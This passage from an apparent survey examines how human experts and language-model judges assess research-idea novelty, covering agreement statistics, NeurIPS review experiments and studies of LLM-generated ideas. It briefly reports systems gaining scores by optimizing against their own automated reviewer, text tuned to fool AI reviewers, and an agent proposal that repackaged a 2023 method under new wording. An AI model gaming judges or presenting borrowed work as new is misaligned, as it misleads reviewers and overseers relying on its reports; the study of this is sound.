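A proposal might estimate the number of bugs in a program from the overlap between two inspectors' lists, using a method ecologists developed to count fish. One reviewer scores its novelty 8 out of 10 and another scores it 3. The gap may be noise, if one of them would score the proposal differently next week. The reviewers may also apply different standards, with one giving credit for moving a method into a new field and the other expecting a new method. Or only one of them may have read the ecology literature. In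 that case, they have different reference corpora C in the score s(P, C), and each score may be right for its own corpus.

If two reviewers have read the same papers, made no mistakes and agreed on the question, but still disagree, there may be no fact that would settle it. This is the strongest sense of "subjective", and it probably applies only to part of novelty. Whether an earlier paper contains the same method is a factual question that anyone can answer by reading the paper, but how much credit a new combination deserves is closer to a convention.

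Reviewers appear to differ in both their standards and their knowledge. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) analyzed reviews of 182 ICLR submissions. Some reviewers gave one verdict on the whole paper, while others compared each contribution with earlier work. Some looked mainly for new methods, while others judged the system as a whole and adjusted their expectations to the maturity of the field. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) cites earlier research showing that novelty judgments depend on what a person already knows, and that experts can often tell when two ideas are similar but struggle to explain what makes an idea new.

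### Agreement corrected for chance

Two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two experts sort 20 ideas into "novel" and "not novel", and each calls 5 of them novel. They both pick the same 2 ideas, and each picks 3 that the other rejects, so they agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. By chance they would both say "novel" 0.25 × 0.25 of the time and both say "not novel" 0.75 × 0.75 of the time, which adds up to 62.5%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore only (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.2.

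*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that kappa falls when one category dominates. If two experts each call 5 of 100 ideas novel, with 2 in common, they agree on 94% of the ideas, but kappa is only 0.37. Kappa also handles only two raters and unordered categories.

For scores out of ten, researchers often use **Krippendorff's alpha** to measure agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings (*Rating Roulette*, 2025). It can also treat a gap between 5 and 6 as smaller than a gap between 2 and 9. By convention, an alpha above 0.667 supports tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 supports strong ones (*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, 2026).

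### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that completed both reviews.

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

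The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. Chance alone would produce 61% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. Each committee accepted about half of the papers the other accepted.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and Yamada and colleagues later used the results as the human benchmark for their Automated Reviewer. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35%, so kappa was again about a third. This slightly overstates agreement, because 118 of the 882 papers were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews and count as agreements by default. Without them, kappa is about 0.31.

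The results from 2014 and 2021 are close even though submissions grew more than fivefold, so the conference's growth does not seem to have caused the inconsistency. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special recognition and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

Some of this inconsistency is harmless. When the organizers showed committee members the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses were that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the members stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as very similar earlier work. But in 24 cases, two unanimous committees reached opposite decisions.

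Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the differences between scores come from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so generosity and harshness account for only about 9% of the variation, and the chairs can correct for them. The shared and personal parts are almost equal. The personal part combines random error with real differences in taste and knowledge. Cortes and Lawrence could not separate these because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

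Lack of information does not seem to fully explain why experts disagree. In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though they presumably knew the papers and the surrounding literature far better than any reviewer.

Beygelzimer and colleagues cite studies outside machine learning in which reviewers of journal manuscripts and grant proposals also often disagreed. Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues, for example, found in 2012 that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable.

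### Agreement about novelty alone

Acceptance decisions combine novelty with rigor, clarity and importance, and reviewers' novelty scores are hard to separate from their view of a paper's quality. The 2014 review form included a separate question closer to novelty, which asked reviewers to identify papers that were "very different, original, or otherwise potentially impactful". The two committees' answers had a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their quality scores. The comparison is imperfect because the question mixes originality with impact, and its two-point scale carries less information than the ten-point scale used for quality. But it gives no reason to think that reviewers agree more about originality than about quality.

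Agreement can be higher between two people who work closely together. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two of the researchers rated 51 ideas, most of them generated by a language model, as novel, moderately novel or not novel, with a kappa of 0.64. They then rated another set of 51, including 17 of the original ideas, using only a fixed collection of relevant papers, and kappa rose to 0.68.

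The improvement is small and was measured on a partly different set of ideas, so it is weak evidence that a shared corpus helps. The remaining eight disagreements are more informative. In four, one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper, which is an error of fact. In two, the experts gave different weight to a subtle contribution, which is a difference in standards. They did not explain the other two.

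### When experts rated a model's ideas as more novel

The most thorough comparison of human and machine ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Of the 104 natural language processing researchers who took part, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. Every idea proposed a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as factuality and safety.

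The competing ideas came from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It retrieved papers on each topic, generated 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. It expanded these into proposals and ranked them in a tournament. One of the researchers chose a third group of ideas by hand from the agent's output.

To make the comparison fair, people and the agent followed the same template and covered the same mix of topics, and a language model rewrote every proposal in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and agent proposals apart were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 without knowing its source.

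| Average score | Human ideas | Agent's ideas | Agent's ideas, chosen by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. The writers spent an average of 5.5 hours on their ideas, and 37 of the 49 came up with theirs specifically for the study. On average, they ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

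The reviewers agreed poorly about individual ideas. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.24 for their novelty scores, far below the conventional minimum of 0.667. Two reviewers of the same idea gave the same score only 20% of the time, and their scores differed by 1.8 points on average, more than twice the 0.8-point gap between the human ideas and the agent's.

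These findings are compatible because random disagreement mostly cancels out when averaged over more than 100 reviews per group. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers of this kind tended to find this agent's ideas more novel, but poor evidence about whether any particular idea was novel. However, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most reviewers share.

That result comes from a June 2024 model, which newer models have long since overtaken. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a blind review of proposals from newer agents, some running on models released in 2026, alongside papers from the same year. The proposals scored lower than the papers on most of the qualities rated. Published papers are a much higher standard than the ideas people wrote within ten days for the earlier review, so the lower scores do not mean that models got worse. Reviewers were also more than 45 percentage points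 more likely to label the agents' proposals as AI-generated, so this review was less blind in practice than the earlier one.

### After somebody tries the idea

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers carried out 43 of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the agent. Participants received ideas at random from their preferred topics. Each had three months, spent about 100 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the papers and code.

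| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's advantage disappeared on every score, and its ideas ended up below the human ones. With only 43 projects, none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. However, the agent's scores fell more than the human scores, and that difference is significant.

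The fall in effectiveness scores is unsurprising, because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work and the later ones could see the results. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because testing an idea should not change its novelty relative to a fixed body of earlier work. The change of reviewers and the publication of new papers probably don't explain it, since both also affected the human ideas, whose novelty score barely moved. More likely, the first reviewers based their novelty ratings partly on how promising the proposals seemed, and disappointing results made the ideas seem less promising. Reviewers may also find it easier to recognize a familiar method once they see it working.

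Practical compromises explain little of the change. For six of the agent's ideas, the participant used automatic scoring instead of the planned study with human judges. Leaving these six out did not change the conclusions.

### When experts look for the source

Reviewers in the original study spent an average of 32 minutes on each idea. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not novel, although they had not been told to assume that a source existed. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 NLP experts to assume that there was a source and search for it.

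The experts examined 50 machine-written documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on the experts' stated specialties, generated with a slightly reduced version of Si and colleagues' agent. The other 14 were showcase examples, four from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant a large part of it combined two or three earlier papers. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score according to their replies.

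With that confirmation, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5. Including cases in which the earlier authors could not be reached, the total is 18 (36%). Five of the 14 showcase examples were among the confirmed cases.

One of them is a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which follows a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's confidence in its answers. Gupta and Pruthi matched the two methods component by component, although the wording differs. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", for example, is called a "resonance graph" in the proposal. The researchers behind the 2023 paper agreed with the assessment. In the original study, the whole panel of reviewers had missed the overlap and given the proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the 4.85 average for the agent's ideas.

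There are good reasons not to read the 24% as the rate at which machine ideas are unoriginal:

- The experts were told to expect copying, which may have made them see too much of it. Authors replied about 18 of the documents that had scored 4 or 5, and their replies lowered six of those below 4.
- The earlier authors are not neutral either, since they might be quick to recognize their own work.
- No expert searched for the sources of human-written proposals in the same way. People also build on earlier methods, so it is impossible to tell from this study whether the agent did so more often.

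However, the experts had limited time and could have missed sources, and Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher. Readers can also compare each proposal in their examples with the paper it resembles, rather than rely on anyone's general impression of novelty.

Compared with Si and colleagues' reviewers, these experts had different instructions, topics they had chosen themselves and a procedure for checking their claims. The study does not show which of these differences mattered most, but more time would not help a reviewer recognize the 2023 paper if they had never read it.

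### What can make ratings more useful

Disagreement does not make expert ratings worthless. An obvious remedy is to **average more raters**, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.24, roughly the figure for novelty in Si and colleagues' data, three raters have a combined reliability of 0.49. Reaching 0.80 takes about 13 raters, which at 32 minutes each is nearly seven hours of expert time per idea. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) applied a version of the formula to actual panels, mostly of two or three reviewers, and estimated a reliability of 0.415. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.61, so the number of raters needed is very uncertain. Cortes and Lawrence found in a simulation of conference review that extra reviewers make decisions more consistent, with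 diminishing returns. A larger panel drawn from the same people would probably have missed the source of the resonance proposal too.

Another remedy is to compare only the extremes, on the theory that people can tell a very novel idea from a stale one even if they disagree about the middle. Si and colleagues ran a similar test, using half of the reviewers to find the top and bottom quarters of ideas and checking whether the other half agreed. Agreement was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of test gave 66% for NeurIPS 2021 and 72% for ICLR 2024, where reviewers read finished papers.

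Extreme cases improve agreement more when they are chosen in advance for being clear. In *PriorProof* (2026), three raters compared pairs of formal proofs for the novelty of their technique. Their agreement, measured with a three-rater version of kappa, was 0.75 on 12 standard pairs and 0.48 on 64 more varied ones. Twelve pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and a research agent's output is not already sorted into clear and difficult cases.

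Schopf and Färber used a related method to build a test set from ICLR reviews. They dropped every paper whose novelty scores differed by more than one point, either between reviewers or between the form's two kinds of novelty, which left 3,535 of 6,410 papers. The remaining labels are more consistent, but they don't test a metric on the papers that people find hard to judge. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree with each other if both picked papers by the length of the reference list.

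The most promising remedy is to require reviewers who call an idea old to name the earlier work. The disputes that Liu and Zhai collected from ICLR reviews all came with evidence of this kind. Gupta and Pruthi's study shows the benefit most clearly, because a named source allowed a third person to confirm or correct the expert's claim. There is little evidence that naming sources also makes raters agree more, mainly a small rise in kappa from 0.64 to 0.68 when two people used the same papers.

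One matching paper can settle that an idea is old, but failing to find one does not settle that it is new.

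## Language models as judges of novelty

Language models are trained on more papers than any human reviewer has read, so they seem well suited to recognizing old ideas. They are also cheap to run. Builders of research agents therefore leave much of the assessment of novelty to novelty judges, which are language models prompted to decide how novel an idea is.

### How a novelty judge works

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges of novelty in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, and their standard prompt is a good example of how such judges are built. They tell the model to act as a senior reviewer for an AI conference and to consider only novelty. They define novelty as a new concept, method or resource, a non-trivial combination of existing ones, or a move into an unexplored problem. They also tell the model not to credit a haphazard chain of common methods. The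 model writes out its reasoning and ends with a 0 or a 1.

In pointwise judging, the model reads one idea and decides whether it is novel. That requires a threshold, which this prompt sets at the standard of a top conference. In pairwise judging, the model reads two ideas and picks the more novel one. This needs no threshold, but a win shows only that the idea beat its rival, as in the AI co-scientist's tournament.

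Models can also favor an idea because of its position in the prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore asked each pairwise judge about each pair six times, three times in each order, and took the majority answer. A judge that always picks the first idea will split 3–3, which counts as a tie. They asked pointwise judges about each idea three times.

Voting reduces random errors. If one call is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. But calls to the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and using one call instead of three changed the pointwise scores of all six judges by less than five points.

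A judge can also receive related work. In this study, a model listed up to three contributions of each idea and wrote five search queries, and the system added the best abstract for each query to the judge's prompt. The judge could then compare the idea with those five abstracts and with what it had learned in training.

### Filtering ideas with the judge that grades them

Sternlicht and colleagues paid about 1.5 cents per verdict from Claude Opus 4.6, while the experts in Si and colleagues' study spent half an hour on each idea. Expert review is impractical for a system that generates thousands of ideas, so builders use a language model inside the system to discard weak ones, and often use a similar judge at the end to report how novel the output is.

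Using the same judge to filter ideas and to grade the winner inflates the result. Suppose a system generates 1,000 ideas, and the judge's score for each is its true novelty plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top idea will score about 4.6 above the average, but on average half of that lead is favorable error. If the same judge grades the winner again, it will repeat its error and give 4.6, while a judge with unrelated errors would give about 2.3. Filtering still helped, but the reported gain is twice the real one.

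The problem gets worse if the system revises an idea until the judge approves, because revisions that exploit the judge's errors also survive. ScientistTwo's papers gained 2.4 points from the automated reviewer the system was optimizing for and 0.1 from one not used in the optimization. Gal (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that text tuned to an AI reviewer can score higher without any improvement in the science.

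Using a different model as the final judge helps only if it makes different errors. Models trained on much the same text may well be biased toward the same kinds of ideas.

### A few words in the prompt

Sternlicht and colleagues studied how much a language model's verdict on novelty depends on choices that builders make without much thought. They took ideas of known novelty from the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the sentences in which a reviewer called a contribution new or not new. A doctoral student checked 50 of these extracts and agreed with the model on 47.

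A paper counted as novel if the conference accepted it, its ratings were in the top tenth of its area, most reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it. The low-novelty papers met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 low-novelty ones. The judges read only the abstracts, without the results, because a newly generated idea has no results.

In a second set, the researchers replaced the low-novelty papers with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote each idea in one attempt from the name of a research area, with no access to the literature. The researchers assumed that each idea was less novel than the paper they paired it with.

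The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers changed one thing at a time, including the wording of the question. Three short prompts, adapted from one by Si and colleagues, differ by only a few words. One says that reviewers for a top AI conference judged one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asks the model to pick the one they judged novel. Another leaves out the reviewers and asks which idea is novel. The last asks which idea reviewers judged *more* novel.

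The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the pairs that contain a generated idea. A tie counts as half correct, so guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Standard prompt | "Which was judged novel?" | "Which is novel?" | "Which was judged more novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
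| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 | 62.7 |

When the prompt no longer mentioned reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 40.9%, which is worse than guessing, and it changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. These accuracy figures count ties as errors, as the study's main results do.

Testing on published papers would not have predicted this. When both ideas came from people, GPT-5.4 lost about 7 points after the same change of wording and Opus 4.6 lost about 21, so GPT-5.4 looked like the steadier judge. Builders usually validate their judges on human-written papers and then apply them to generated ideas.

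The near-perfect scores also need explaining, because experts find novelty hard to judge. In every pair the correct answer is the idea that a person wrote, so a judge that can recognize a conference paper will do well without assessing novelty, and mentioning reviewers may encourage that. Opus 4.6 still got 96% right after the researchers rewrote all the ideas as short plans to remove differences in style, so any clue that identifies the papers is probably in their content.

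### What holds if the labels are wrong

GPT-5.4 compared the novelty of 154 pairs of ideas under two prompts and gave different verdicts on 86 of the pairs. At most one of two different verdicts on a pair can be right, so at least 86 of its 308 verdicts (28%) were wrong, whatever the true answers are.

The two prompts could measure different things, because the idea a judge expects reviewers to prefer may not be the one it rates as newer. That difference does not seem to explain why GPT-5.4 scored 37 points higher with the standard prompt than with "Which is novel?", since the standard prompt also asks about novelty itself and does not mention an earlier verdict.

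Sternlicht and colleagues also ran a test without labels, which is closer to how people use these judges. They compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model in the same family. Changing the prompt altered between 13% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas beat Sonnet 4.5's in 38% of pairs under the standard prompt and in 67% under the prompt that mentions reviewers. Papers that used different prompts would therefore report quite different results for the same two models.

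The accuracy figures are less reliable, mainly because of the labels for the generated ideas. To check these labels, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that Opus 4.6 had got wrong, without knowing which ideas came from a model. The professor preferred the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This supports the labels, but it is one person's view, and the assumption behind them becomes riskier with generators stronger than Sonnet 4.5.

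The labels for the published papers have a different weakness. A "novel" paper also had to be accepted and highly rated, so a judge that detects general quality would score well. Some of the reviews may not be human opinions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), which studies reviewing in finance and accounting, reports that a detector classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated.

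### More searching, more thinking, more money

Retrieval and longer reasoning, the usual ways to improve a judge, helped little in tests by Sternlicht and colleagues. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered performance by at most 7 points, and GPT-5.4 did better on single ideas with less reasoning. Adding related papers improved performance by at most 16 points, and only for some judges.

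To find out why, the researchers read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 was right without the retrieved papers and wrong with them. In five of these, reviewers had called the idea novel but GPT-5.4 judged it not novel, typically after matching each part to a different paper or finding one close precursor.

The other five were generated ideas, and on these the judge made the opposite error. One proposed learning representations of taste and smell from images, text and molecular structure. Without retrieved papers, GPT-5.4 called it a broad combination of known parts. With five abstracts in the prompt, none of which covered the whole idea, it judged the idea novel. In effect, it compared the idea with those five papers alone instead of with everything it had learned in training. The wording of the retrieval prompt encouraged this by calling for novelty relative to the papers supplied.

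A much stronger search did not fix the problem. The researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, search the web without limit at very high reasoning effort. It scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 did when given the ordinary five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much.

They also tested two judges that other researchers had designed specifically for novelty: the Idea Novelty Checker, which retrieves, filters and ranks papers before it decides, and The AI Scientist's own literature check. The next table shows their macro-F1 scores with Opus 4.6 on the 299 human-written ideas, judged one at a time. F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class that the judge finds). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel", and 100 is perfect.

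| Judge, running on Claude Opus 4.6 | Macro-F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, low reasoning | 73.9 | $2.43 |
| Standard prompt, high reasoning | 80.6 | $13.67 |
| Standard prompt with five retrieved abstracts | 80.2 | $24.84 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 56.0 | $30.11 |
| The AI Scientist's check | 65.2 | $77.91 |

The cheapest prompt beat both specialized judges for as little as 1/32 of the price. It also beat them with GPT-5.4 and on the set with generated ideas. With GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist's check rarely rated an idea as novel, so using it as a filter would discard most of the good ideas along with the bad.

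### Research questions: two experts against two models

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* replaces ideas with research questions, which are easier to compare because they do not specify a method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer-science papers. Language models identified the gaps in earlier work that each paper addressed and wrote down the questions it pursued. Human checkers confirmed all 50 of the questions they examined.

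Six models then read each case's background papers and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap and for non-obviousness. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the published one in 27% of cases when they scored each question alone, and in 49% when they saw the questions side by side.

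Two human experts made 50 blind comparisons between the published question and the best of GPT-5.5's five, considering only non-obviousness.

| Who judged | Preferred the published question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts and the models lean in opposite directions, but the evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. Comparing the published question with the best of five generated ones favors the generated side. If a judge ranked all six at random, a generated question would come first five times out of six, or 83% of the time. Gemini could therefore have reached 82% because it couldn't tell the questions apart, not because it preferred machine-written ones. The human sample is also small. Expert 2 preferred the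 published question 28 times and the generated one 19 times, and coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, but with the models on only 22% to 40%. Most of that difference comes from the judges' overall leanings. After a correction for chance based on the shares in the table, agreement on particular questions was low throughout, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.21 between the two experts, 0.09 between the two models, and 0.03 to 0.06 between an expert and a model.

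#### Narrow questions

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow, often a small change to one of the background papers. The researchers first tried to measure this with embeddings, but the published questions turned out to be closer to the background papers than the generated ones were. When the researchers instead asked the two model judges which question in each of 50 pairs was less tied to its sources, one judge chose the published question in 82% of pairs and the other in 90%.

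The figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that human judgments of novelty correlate strongly with breadth. The models' choices on breadth matched expert 1's choices on non-obviousness in 72% and 76% of pairs, but the models and the expert each picked the published question most of the time, and correcting for the agreement this would produce by chance leaves a kappa below 0.2. For expert 2, the match was no better than chance.

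In a more persuasive follow-up experiment, the researchers removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt that generates questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote broader questions. The model judge's average score for originality fell from 2.39 to 1.90, and its score for non-obviousness fell from 1.81 to 1.46. Experts confirmed that the new questions were broader but still preferred the published ones.

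So this judge gave higher novelty scores to narrower questions. Those scores were right if novelty means absence from a corpus, since a narrow question is less likely to appear in any earlier paper. But the experts were asked whether a good researcher would have found the question obvious, and people who build research agents usually care about novelty in that sense.

### Good reasons, poor scores

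A language model's written reasons for a novelty score can be much better than the score itself. Schopf and Färber tested seven models on 277 research ideas, the test portion of a set of 1,381 drawn from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Each idea came with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers. The models scored novelty from 1 ("not novel") to 5 and explained each score. The human scores were averages of the reviewers' ratings, converted to the same scale.

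The seven models were three versions of Llama, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5. The best, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, lower than the score of about 18.5 expected from picking at random. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would have been off by only 0.86. No model correctly identified any idea that deserved a 1. The models gave mostly 3s and 4s, which credited most ideas with some novelty.

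GPT-5's explanations look far better. GPT-4.1 judged that they covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Under 1% of GPT-5's own points lacked support in the material it had read.

That coverage figure is probably too high. It is the number of the model's arguments that the reviewers' text supports, divided by the number of arguments the reviewers made and capped at 100%. If the reviewers made two arguments and the model made one of them twice, the model scores 100%. The models also wrote much more than the reviewers, which gave them more chances to repeat a point. The reviewers' text was itself a summary written by GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models under test.

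The gap between reasons and scores is large even with a generous discount. This would make sense if, for models as for human reviewers, identifying what is already known is a separate task from deciding how much credit the rest deserves. The models had the abstracts for the first task, but their five-line rubric did not specify how much credit reviewers at this conference give.

Newer judges may do better on the same rubric. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of 20 ideas with the average rating of three doctoral students. The rank correlation was 0.68 when novelty was judged against the eight papers behind each idea, and 0.50 when papers from a web search were added. Agreement was therefore better when the reference corpus was small and the same for everyone. But with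 only 20 ideas, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. These results do not contradict those of Schopf and Färber, because a judge can rank ideas well even when its scores are wrong.

### Better reviews, uncertain verdicts

The best evidence for AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Their data cover 124 papers and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before journal submission. These reviews are unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high in quality.

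Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed every paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample without knowing which were which. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims roughly one-third as often as the human reviews.

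To address the concern that a model might favor prose written by another model, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. Because of these checks, and because the editors' judgments do not depend on a model, it is hard to dismiss the result as an artifact.

But King and Worthington's study provides little evidence about novelty verdicts. The service tells its reviewers to help the author revise the paper and not to concentrate on whether it meets a journal's standard. The study compared the quality of advice and had no correct verdicts to check reviewers against. It also did not measure whether the papers improved.

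Errors in advice also do less harm than errors in a novelty verdict. An author can check each comment against the paper and ignore the bad ones, whereas a system that filters ideas acts on a one-word verdict without anyone checking it. Schopf and Färber's results show that a model can get most of the comments right and still get the novelty score wrong.

Other evidence on AI reviewing is also mixed. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites a study in which the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. This is a good result, but human reviewers agree rather poorly, and the scores rated papers overall rather than their novelty. At the AAAI-26 conference, authors and committee members rated AI reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors.

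In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 articles published in 2026 by journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The share of articles for which a model recommended major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another, so these two models disagreed about at least 165 articles. As with GPT-5.4's changing verdicts, this inconsistency is a problem whichever verdicts are correct. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, individual models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

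The AI reviews in King and Worthington's study suggest a more modest job for a novelty judge: naming the earlier paper and explaining the overlap, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. Such a judge can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone checks its claims.

### Judges that nobody has tested

None of these comparisons with human judgments used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the models behind Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarm. Stronger models may well be steadier judges. With the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 was 88% accurate on pairs with generated ideas, against 72% for Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.4, the newest of the three GPT judges, had the largest swing, so newer models are not always steadier.

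A fair test of the newer models would need labels from a later conference than ICLR 2026. The ICLR 2026 reviews went online in November 2025, so these models may have been trained on them and could recall which papers the reviewers called novel. Sternlicht and colleagues designed their pipeline to be rerun on new reviews, and their whole study cost about $15,000, including discarded runs.

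## Scoring creativity and consistency

Even a perfect measure of novelty would not show whether an idea is valuable. A program that strings random words together will write sentences nobody has written before, but nearly all of them will be useless. Psychologists therefore usually define creativity as novelty plus value, where value means that the idea works or is useful for some purpose. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul et al., 2024) calls this the standard definition, although theorists have proposed more than a hundred others.

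Value has to be judged separately from novelty. Searching a reference corpus can show whether an idea is absent from it, but the idea's usefulness depends on who wants it and why, and can change. Ismayilzada and colleagues point out that people recognized the worth of Bach and Van Gogh only long after their deaths. Some researchers would drop value from the definition of creativity, partly because in art novelty can itself make a work valuable. That argument is weaker in science, where a new treatment that fails is usually worth much less than one that works. Other theorists add surprise as a third requirement. AutoDiscovery measures surprise as a change in a model's own beliefs.

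How a score combines novelty and value also affects how ideas rank. Suppose one idea scores 10 for novelty and 0 for value, and another scores 5 for each. Both average 5, but their products are 0 and 25. The product better fits the standard definition of creativity, which requires both.

### Counting the changes that helped

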